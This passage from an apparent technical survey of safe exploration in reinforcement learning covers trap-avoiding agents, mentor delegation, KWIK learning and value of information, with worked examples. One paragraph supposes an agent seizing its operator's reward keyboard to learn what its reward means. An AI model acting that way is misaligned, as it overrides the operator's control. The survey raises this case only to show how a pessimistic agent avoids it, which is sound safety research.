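Even this relaxed standard requires dangerous exploration. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter study asymptotically optimal agents. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value available from its current position. They prove that if a situation keeps recurring, the agent will respond infinitely often by following any given computable plan for any given number of steps.

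Suppose an agent tries some sequence of actions 50 times and then never again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st try, and then gives the highest reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never makes the 51st try in either. In the second environment, it therefore falls short of the best value forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found such a state could stop exploring.

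If a sequence of actions has even a small chance of destroying the agent, repeating it enough times makes destruction almost certain. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per try, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes impossible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call that incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. The theorem does not give a time by which either outcome must occur.

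One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually jump to find out.

An agent that maximizes expected reward under its beliefs can decide to stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with prior probability 1/2 it never starts to pay. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, the agent assigns probability 102/103 to the action never paying. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. Whether such an agent stops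 exploring before it falls into a trap depends on its prior.

### Letting the mentor explore

A mentor who avoids traps can explore for the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the limit, its policy performs at least as well as the mentor's.

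Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid where stepping into a trap meant a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. But Mentee has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own beliefs, and it can still enter a trap if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

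### Kosoy's delegation rule

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound that counts all the reward lost by entering a trap, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the starting state, without restarts. The agent knows the reward of each state and has a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis pairs a transition rule with a policy that the mentor might be following. At every step the agent either acts or delegates, and after delegating it sees the mentor's action and the next state.

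The mentor must meet two conditions. It never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The algorithm works in blocks of T steps:

1. At the start of a block, sample a hypothesis from the current beliefs.
2. At each step, find the action that is best under the sampled hypothesis.
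3. Delegate if, under any remaining hypothesis, the mentor would never take that action in this state. Otherwise, take it.
4. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, and discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If step 4 removes the sampled hypothesis, then for the rest of the block the agent takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates to the mentor if no action passes.

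The test works because the mentor takes only safe actions. If the mentor has some chance of taking an action under every remaining hypothesis, and one of those hypotheses is true, the action is safe. The agent discards unlikely hypotheses because even one could make it keep delegating to the mentor, but this carries a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

In a version of Heaven or Hell with two hypotheses, the mentor always takes the first action if one hypothesis is true and always takes the second if the other is true. Whichever hypothesis the agent samples, the other one fails the test, so the agent delegates. The mentor's choice then rules out the false hypothesis, so the agent needs only one query.

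In general, the agent gains an expected information of at least order ηε from each delegation and starts with only ln N to learn, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). With the best choice of η and T, regret on a scale from 0 to 1 is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a discount factor of 0.9999, which corresponds to a horizon of about 10,000 steps, gives a regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations. The regret does not include a penalty for delegating.

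The constants are large, however. Both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses, and the regret bound then guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and the designer has to set η and T in advance for a particular discount factor.

But the mentor can be very weak. A bandit has no traps, so a mentor that pulls arms at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to that mentor would have high regret forever, but Kosoy's agent learns to pull the best arm.

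### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter drop the requirement of finitely many states and hypotheses. Their agent may never see the same situation twice, and what happens next may depend on its entire history. It holds beliefs about two things. A world-model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history and action, and a mentor-model describes how the mentor chooses actions. The agent scales values to lie between 0 and 1. At each step it does the following:

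1. Rank the world-models by their current probability, and take them from the top until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. For each policy, find the lowest value that any of these models gives it. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and call the result Y.
3. Sample one world-model and one mentor-model from the current beliefs, and let X be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
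4. Draw a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. Defer to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

The agent updates its beliefs about the world after every step, but its beliefs about the mentor only after a query. The share β controls how pessimistic it is. Suppose it has three world-models and a choice between a familiar plan and a new one:

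| World-model | Belief | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 |

With β = 0.90, the agent considers only the first two models, which together hold 0.95 of its belief. In these models, the new plan is worth at least 0.80 and the familiar one at least 0.50, so the agent chooses the new plan. With β = 0.96, it must also consider the third model, where the new plan is worthless, so it chooses the familiar plan and Y is 0.50.

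Cohen and Hutter built this rule by reversing the optimistic rule in Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). The optimistic agent takes the maximum over world-models where the pessimist takes the minimum. In the table, it picks the new plan because the first model gives that plan 0.90. It follows the plan until an observation contradicts the model, then deletes the model and chooses again.

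If the agent has m deterministic models and one of them is true, it falls more than ε short of the best available value on at most m × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps. With ten models, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 460 steps, and the largest possible value is 10. But the best available value again means the best from the agent's current position. In Heaven or Hell, the optimist may choose hell, see its mistake at once and make no further errors by this count.

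Sunehag and Hutter (2015) acknowledge that an agent can meet such a bound by destroying itself. They suggest that the agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in at least one model, then choose optimistically among the rest, but in Heaven or Hell this rules out both actions.

### Why the pessimist needs a mentor

The third model in the table makes the same predictions as the first unless someone tries the new plan. Experience with the familiar plan can refute the second model, but it cannot change the odds between the other two, which stay at 14 to 1. An agent with β = 0.96 will therefore always include the third model when it considers the worst case, so it will never try the new plan, which could refute that model. LCB neglects a better arm for the same reason.

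Deferring to the mentor can end the deadlock. Suppose the agent has refuted the second model, so that Y is 0.60, and thinks the mentor might take the new plan. If it samples the first world-model and a mentor-model that takes the plan, X is 0.90, and the agent defers with probability 0.15. If the mentor then takes the plan and rewards continue, this refutes the third model and the agent can use the plan itself. If the third model is true and the mentor knows it, the mentor keeps to the familiar plan, and the agent gradually learns this and has less reason to ask.

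### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their first result is that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and their second is that the probability of querying the mentor goes to zero. If some pair of a world-model and a mentor-model stays plausible and keeps predicting a higher value from deferring than from the agent's own policy, the agent keeps deferring until it has tested that prediction. Either the prediction turns out to be false, or the agent learns to do as well itself.

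The first result compares values from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap could satisfy it. A third result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, protects against traps. It applies to any event that has never happened and that a program could detect from the agent's history within set limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes the event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers do not have to write the program or even know which event is dangerous.

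The proof uses a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can favor the true model over the copy. The agent's belief in the true model rarely falls far below its starting level, so its belief in the copy rarely does either. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers, and every policy that would cause the event at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks a policy with a higher worst-case value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, because otherwise the agent might come to expect zero reward in ordinary situations and keep deferring.

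The probability that the theorem's guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial belief in the doomed copy. If that belief is one in a million, ensuring a failure rate of at most 1 percent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The agent usually starts with less belief in the doomed copy when the event takes a long program to describe, so avoiding such events requires more pessimism. Designers can make failure less likely by letting the mentor act for a long time first, which raises the agent's belief in the true model and its copies. The theorem also applies to welcome events, so the agent's caution can prevent new kinds of success as well as new kinds of accidents.

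A very pessimistic agent does more than imitate its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0.5, and so averages 0.75 per step. For every β below 1, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run.

Cohen and Hutter give only an informal argument that the agent would beat a human mentor at complex tasks. An agent with β = 0.99 should exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99 percent certain, and Cohen and Hutter think people very often miss such patterns.

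They also suggest, again informally, that pessimism could protect against a badly defined reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward is whatever number someone types, or that it reflects the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimist that takes both possibilities seriously judges seizing the keyboard by the lower of its two possible values, which is small because the operator would object.

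### Computation, missing models and speed

The agent takes far too much computation to run except with very simple models. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible history up to its planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible combinations. A discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01 require a horizon of 44 steps, so the algorithm must examine about 5 × 10³⁹ histories for each decision.

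All three results also assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. This assumption is easy to accept if the class contains every computable model, but then nobody can calculate the agent's beliefs exactly. A small class makes the calculation possible but may leave out the true model, as may Kosoy's list of N hypotheses. The precedent theorem also requires the class to contain the doomed copies.

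The first two results are asymptotic, so they do not show how long the agent takes to match its mentor or how many queries it makes before then. Those quantities are hard to bound, partly because an agent's confidence in a statement about the whole future, such as "reward will never be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get around this by relying on confidence about the near future, which usually grows much sooner. Their agent maximizes ordinary expected value, which is simpler than searching for the worst case. It is cautious because its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain only a little from trying something new but could lose a great deal. Suppose L is 99, current practice is worth 0.90, and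 a new plan promises 1.00 but might lead to −99 forever. The plan is worth taking only if the chance of that outcome is below 1 in 1,000.

This agent defers to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. It also hands over control at random times, for stretches that grow longer but start less often. It can have several mentors, and its regret against the best of them is of order T^(2/3+ε) for any small ε > 0. This regret again compares values from the agent's current position. The agent's optimizing policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this safety bound does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex.

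Even so, the mentor has to work for a very long time. In the schedule that Ebtekar and Cohen analyze, a random handover to the mentor starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the mentor is in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 percent after a trillion.

The agent is also an ideal, since nobody can compute its prior. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives how accurate a learned substitute must be for the agent to defer when it should. If the substitute's probabilities for any set of futures are wrong by at most b, its estimate of the best value is too high by at most (L + 1)b. Adding this margin to the threshold ensures that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. With L = 99, an error of 0.001 raises the threshold from −1 to −0.9. An error of 0.02 raises it to 1, the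 highest possible value, so the agent would always defer.

Cohen and other co-authors also tried an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). This is similar to how behavior regularization keeps an offline learner close to its data. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference by having the agent ask for help in states unlike those it has seen.

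## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent can act when it has advice about a similar state and ask a mentor when it has none. This rule requires a measure of how similar two states are and a mentor who is available when asked.

Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that learned multi-step tasks from rewards and could also ask for help. Later work defined more precisely when such an agent knows enough to act on its own.

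### Answering accurately or admitting ignorance

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner, called KWIK after the title, that starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. An adversary may choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees the output, possibly with noise. One inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times, however long the run lasts.

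Suppose ten people drink at a bar. One of them starts a fight on every visit unless one particular other person is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. If it memorizes guest lists, it may have to answer "I don't know" 1,024 times. It can instead keep track of the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker and predict only when all the remaining pairs agree. The outcome it sees after each "I don't know" then rules out at least one pair, so it gives that answer fewer than 90 times. Noise makes learning slower. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the learner has to see 185 flips before it answers.

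When a learner outputs "I don't know", the agent must still decide what to do next. In another example, an agent travels repeatedly to the same goal by one of three paths. It knows three features of every stretch of road, and the cost of a stretch is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. The middle path has a cost of 13 and the top path 12. After one trip along the middle path, ordinary regression can fit the data with weights that predict a cost of 14 for the top path, so the agent never tries it. A KWIK learner detects that the top path includes a stretch whose cost the data do not determine. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the path and finds that its total cost is lower than the middle path's. This optimism works because a bad trip does little harm. Where a trial could be fatal, the agent can instead call a mentor when the learner outputs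 "I don't know".

A learner that never guesses may have to ask for help very often. Suppose an alarm sounds only when all of certain switches are on, and the learner must find out which of 40 switches matter. A learner that is allowed to guess can predict "no alarm" whenever it is unsure and make at most 41 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" about a million times, because it must ask even when the answer is "no alarm", which rules out very little. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore combined the two kinds of learner so that the agent uses a teacher only for what it cannot learn efficiently by itself.

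Selective sampling, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyzed in 2006, also accepts some mistakes. The learner decides at random whether to ask for the correct answer, with a probability that varies by input. A spam filter, for instance, might ask most often about messages near the borderline between spam and legitimate mail. The analysis gives upper limits on the expected numbers of mistakes and questions. Li, Littman and Walsh point out that such a learner does not meet the KWIK standard, because it can make a mistake at any time.

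Neither approach accounts for how much harm a particular mistake does. KWIK forbids all inaccurate predictions, and selective sampling counts all mistakes equally. If some mistakes are irreparable and others trivial, an agent could instead make sure that any mistakes it makes do little harm.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees an input in each round and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, even if the risks in different rounds are related. The agent never sees a payoff, because in the real world people can observe whether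 a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving the run minus the agent's. Most online learning theory requires only that the average regret per round go to zero, which is far too weak here. Over 10,000 rounds, a total regret of 100 (√10,000) averages 0.01 per round, which is respectable for a bandit algorithm. But an agent with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in every round has less than one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving 10,000 rounds. Even with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round, its chance is only 37 percent. For the total risk to vanish as runs get longer, the risk per round has to shrink faster than one over the number of rounds.

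The total risk can't fall during a run, since the agent can't undo a risk it has already taken. But the total is smaller for longer runs than for shorter ones, because the designer makes the agent more cautious from the start when it has more rounds to survive.

### Local generalization

To use advice in new states, the agent needs some link between one state and another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a. For any two inputs x and x′,

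|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

The left side is the payoff lost by doing in x what the mentor would do in x′. If L is 0.5 and the two inputs are 0.02 apart, doing this adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe.

Being able to ask a mentor for help does not by itself prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky action, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice about one.

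Suppose there are a million rounds, 30,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has no advice for at least 29,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action has, on average, only a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent has only about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

The mentor's policy must therefore come from a class that is simple enough to learn, and the agent must know the class. A common measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For two actions, it is the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign actions in every possible combination. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c meters" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for a far obstacle but not for a nearer one.

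A finite VC dimension suffices if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. For fully adversarial inputs, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove their guarantee for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for the braking rules. They also show that the problem is solvable for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, but leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

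### The algorithm

The agent combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a test of distance:

1. Keep a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the mentor's class.
2. Draw a policy at random according to the weights, and find the action it proposes.
3. Among the recorded inputs for which the mentor took that same action, find the one nearest to the current input.
4. If it is farther away than a threshold, or if there is none, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and record it. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
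5. In a random share of rounds, ask in any case, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

Step 3 compares the input only with records of the proposed action. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the mentor chose "go" at 0.30 and "stop" at 0.60. If the new input is 0.58 and the agent proposes "stop", the nearest matching record is 0.02 away, so the agent acts. If it proposes "go", the nearest matching record is 0.28 away, so it asks the mentor.

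Hedge keeps the number of wrong proposals low, and the distance test limits the risk that each one adds. If a wrong proposal passes the test, the mentor took the same action for an input within the threshold distance of the current one, so the added risk is at most L times the threshold. The total added risk is at most this amount times the number of wrong proposals.

For n-dimensional inputs and T rounds, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to other factors. Ignoring those factors, one dimension and a million rounds give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions.

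### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent with only one attempt could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process where some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2025) answers this question.

At each step the agent sees the state and decides whether to ask the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. It still never observes rewards. Regret compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent. Both runs begin at the same starting point, and each continues through the states that its own actions lead to. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that enters hell while the mentor enters heaven has a regret of T − 1. Cohen and Hutter's measure would compare the two only from the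 agent's position in hell.

The proof uses three reductions to turn one learning problem into another. The figures below are for one dimension and a million steps, and they omit constants, logarithms and the factors for the complexity of the policy class.

The first reduction starts from an algorithm with full feedback, meaning it is told the correct action after every round. Plaut and colleagues run it on a random sample of k rounds out of T, which multiplies its bound on mistakes by T/k. When k is about 32,000, the factor is 32. Because the mentor's policy is in the class, some policy predicts the mentor perfectly, so the bound with full feedback grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The usual bound for full feedback, of order √T, would be too weak for the later steps.

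The second reduction adds the distance test to any such algorithm, with a threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)), which is 0.001 here. If L is 1, each of the roughly 32 wrong proposals adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.03. This is three times the risk in the 2024 result, but with about a third as many questions.

The distance test causes few questions. When the agent asks even though its proposed action was right, the state must be more than 0.001 from every earlier state where this happened with the same action. Only about 1,000 states that far apart fit between 0 and 1.

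The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Write s for the agent's state, a for its action and s^m for the mentor's state at the same step. The regret of that step is the average of

[r(s^m, π(s^m)) − r(s, π(s))] + [r(s, π(s)) − r(s, a)].

The first bracket is state-based regret, the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, which would remain even if the mentor took over from there. The second is action-based regret, the loss from acting differently from the mentor in the agent's own state. In hell the mentor could do no better than the agent, so all later regret is state-based.

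Action-based regret is easy to limit. The agent takes about 32 wrong actions, each of which loses at most 1.

To bound state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues use the fact that the agent never sees payoffs, so its behavior doesn't depend on them. This means the guarantee from the second reduction covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones unrelated to catastrophe. They choose a set of states and let the payoff be the probability that the next state falls in it. The guarantee then implies that at every step, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is within about 0.03 of the mentor's. The agent's expected reward per step therefore differs from the mentor's by at most about 0.03, or 32,000 over a million steps.

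This argument requires local generalization for the transition probabilities, meaning that similar states must lead to similar next states when the agent uses the mentor's action. The rewards need not vary smoothly.

### What each dimension costs

The final theorem states that regret is at most of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d ln T + 1/σ),

where d is the VC dimension of the policy class. The number of questions has the same power of T, multiplied by a factor that depends on d, σ and how widely the states are spread. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero, but the decline is very slow in high dimensions. The table leaves out all factors except the power of T.

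| Dimensions | Exponent | Regret or questions in a million steps | Steps until the rate falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The missing factors make the regret bound much larger. If L, d, σ and the hidden constant all equal 1, the last factor is about 15 at a million steps, which raises the bound for one dimension to about 470,000. For five dimensions, the bound is well over a million, which is more than the agent could lose.

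The exponent is large because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with examples. Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for infinitely many states, which assumed that the agent can recover from any mistake, has the same exponent. They suggest giving the agent an offline dataset at the start, so that it doesn't have to get every example from the mentor.

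Computation is a second obstacle. For smooth states, the list of policies that approximates the mentor's class can have up to (41T)^d entries. When T is a million steps, this is 41 million policies if d is 1 and about 7 × 10²² if d is 3. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Finding a usable distance

The agent doesn't need to know L or have an explicit description of the space, but it has to measure the distance to its nearest relevant record without error. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, size alone would be a poor measure of distance, and a better one would place the two spots far apart.

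An agent that mistakes a familiar state for an unfamiliar one wastes a question, while the opposite mistake leads it to act on advice that may not apply. If L is 1 and the agent measures a distance of 0.001 when the true distance is 0.5, it accepts a possible risk of 50 percent as if it were 0.1 percent. The proof assumes that such errors don't happen, which amounts to assuming a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built one.

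Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied asking for help under goal misgeneralization, which is hard for such detectors to catch. Here, an agent learns a substitute goal that matches the intended one during training but not in later use. If the agent's internal representation leaves out the feature that separates the two goals, a distance test based on that representation will not detect the change.

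### When no mentor is available

The guarantees also assume that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act. A thousand agents that each ask 32,000 questions would need 32 million answers. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The policy is good for one typical input, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that input. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have got by committing.

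An agent that always commits in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if extreme inputs are common enough. Caution doesn't always keep regret low either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every input is at a distance of 1,000 from the typical one. In one world, committing always gains 1, and in another it loses 999. If both worlds are equally likely, an agent that never commits has an expected regret of 500, and one that commits even once has an expected regret of at least 499.5. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent has no safe way to find out which world it is in.

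Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the typical input and divides it into small cubes. The agent always abstains on inputs outside the ball. It commits on an input inside the ball unless the highest plausible reward for that input's cube is below zero. This makes the agent pessimistic about distant inputs, where a trial could be ruinous, and optimistic about nearby ones, where a bad result does limited harm and the agent learns from it.

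For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Its main term is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), where n is the dimension, and a second term counts the inputs outside the ball. In one dimension over a million rounds, the power of T is 10,000 and the logarithmic factor is about 190, so the main term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most one million, so the guarantee becomes useful only in longer runs.

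The model also requires that doing nothing be safe, but it is not safe for a car in fast traffic or a surgeon halfway through an operation. Because the agent's choices do not affect later inputs, the model contains no traps.

### Only as good as the mentor

Low regret in both of Plaut's models with a mentor means that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the mentor gets through 10,000 rounds without one 37 percent of the time, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

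The agent also cannot learn where the mentor could improve, because its only feedback is the mentor's actions. Kosoy's agent, which knows the rewards, can do much better than its mentor, but only with finitely many states and hypotheses. Plaut's agents can handle states they will never see twice, but they need a mentor who already acts well and always follows the same rule.

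## What a question is worth compared with exploring or playing safe

Plaut's agents ask whenever a state is unfamiliar, even if the answer would make little difference. Decision theorists instead measure an answer's worth by its value of information, which is the reward an agent expects if it learns the answer before choosing, minus the reward it expects if it chooses without learning it.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write this for a question q as

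VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

Here b is the agent's belief, the probability it gives to each possible state of affairs, and V(b) is the expected reward of the action that looks best under that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after answer y. The agent should ask only if VoI(q) exceeds the penalty for asking. If the same action is best after every answer, VoI(q) is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a broader condition for digital assistants: a question has no positive value of information if the answer doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, what the user has authorized, or the value of later actions.

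### A safe action and an unknown one

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.6 per round. An unknown action gives either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability. There are T rounds, and the agent can ask a mentor which reward the unknown action gives, but asking subtracts c from the agent's total reward.

Playing safe earns 0.6T. An agent that asks earns T if the unknown action is good and 0.6T if it is bad. This averages 0.8T, or 0.8T − c after subtracting the penalty c for asking. Compared with playing safe, the information is therefore worth 0.2T before that penalty.

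The agent can also find out by trying the unknown action once. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps taking that action and gets T in total. If the reward is 0 and the agent can recover, it returns to the safe action and gets 0.6(T − 1). The average is 0.8T − 0.3. But if a bad trial ends all reward, as in a trap, exploring yields T half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5T.

| Rounds | Play safe | Explore, bad trial can be undone | Explore, bad trial ends all reward | Ask |
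|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 − c |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 − c |
| 10 | 6 | 7.7 | 5 | 8 − c |
| 1,000 | 600 | 799.7 | 500 | 800 − c |

When a bad trial can be undone, exploring beats playing safe over two or more rounds, because playing safe has an expected loss of 0.2T, which is then greater than the 0.3 expected loss from one trial. The agent should ask if c is below 0.3 and explore otherwise. Adding more rounds does not make the question worth more, because one trial gives the same information for an expected loss of 0.3. With only one round, the agent should ask if c is below 0.2 and play safe otherwise.

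When a bad trial ends all reward, exploring is always worse than playing safe, by 0.1T. The agent should ask if c is below 0.2T and play safe otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, the question is worth up to 200, compared with 0.3 in the recoverable case. If asking is worthwhile, the agent should ask at the start, since each round of delay loses 0.2 on average.

Whether or not mistakes can be undone, an optimist tries the unknown action because its reward might be 1, and a pessimist avoids it because its reward might be 0. Over 1,000 rounds, the pessimist gets 199.7 less expected reward than it would by exploring if mistakes can be undone, and the optimist gets 100 less than it would by playing safe if they can't.

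The value of a question also depends on p, the chance that the unknown action is good. If a bad trial ends all reward, the question is worth 0.4pT when p is at most 0.6, and 0.6(1 − p)T when p is higher. Its value peaks at p = 0.6, where playing safe and exploring have the same expected reward, rather than at p = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain. At p = 0.9 the question is worth only 0.06T. If asking reduces reward by more than that, the agent maximizes its expected reward by exploring without asking, despite a 10 percent risk of losing all reward. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable needs a different objective.

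### Planning over beliefs

One trial settles everything in this example. More often, each trial changes the agent's belief a little, and what the agent learns now affects what is worth learning later. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Duff formulated in 2002, handles this by making the belief part of the state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the combination of an ordinary state s and a belief b a hyperstate. With k steps left, its value is

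V_k(s, b) = max over actions of [expected reward + average of V_{k−1}(s′, b′)],

where s′ is the next state and b′ is the belief after the agent has updated it by Bayes' rule.

A policy that achieves this maximum is called Bayes-optimal. It needs no separate bonus or penalty for uncertainty because, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, it values an action both for its reward and for information that can lead to more reward later. In the example with recoverable mistakes, the value with one round left is 0.6, from playing safe. With two rounds left, trying the unknown action is worth 0.5 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.3, while playing safe twice is worth 1.2, so the agent explores. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration does not try to resolve uncertainty if doing so would not raise future reward. A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only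 on average under the agent's prior, which may be wrong.

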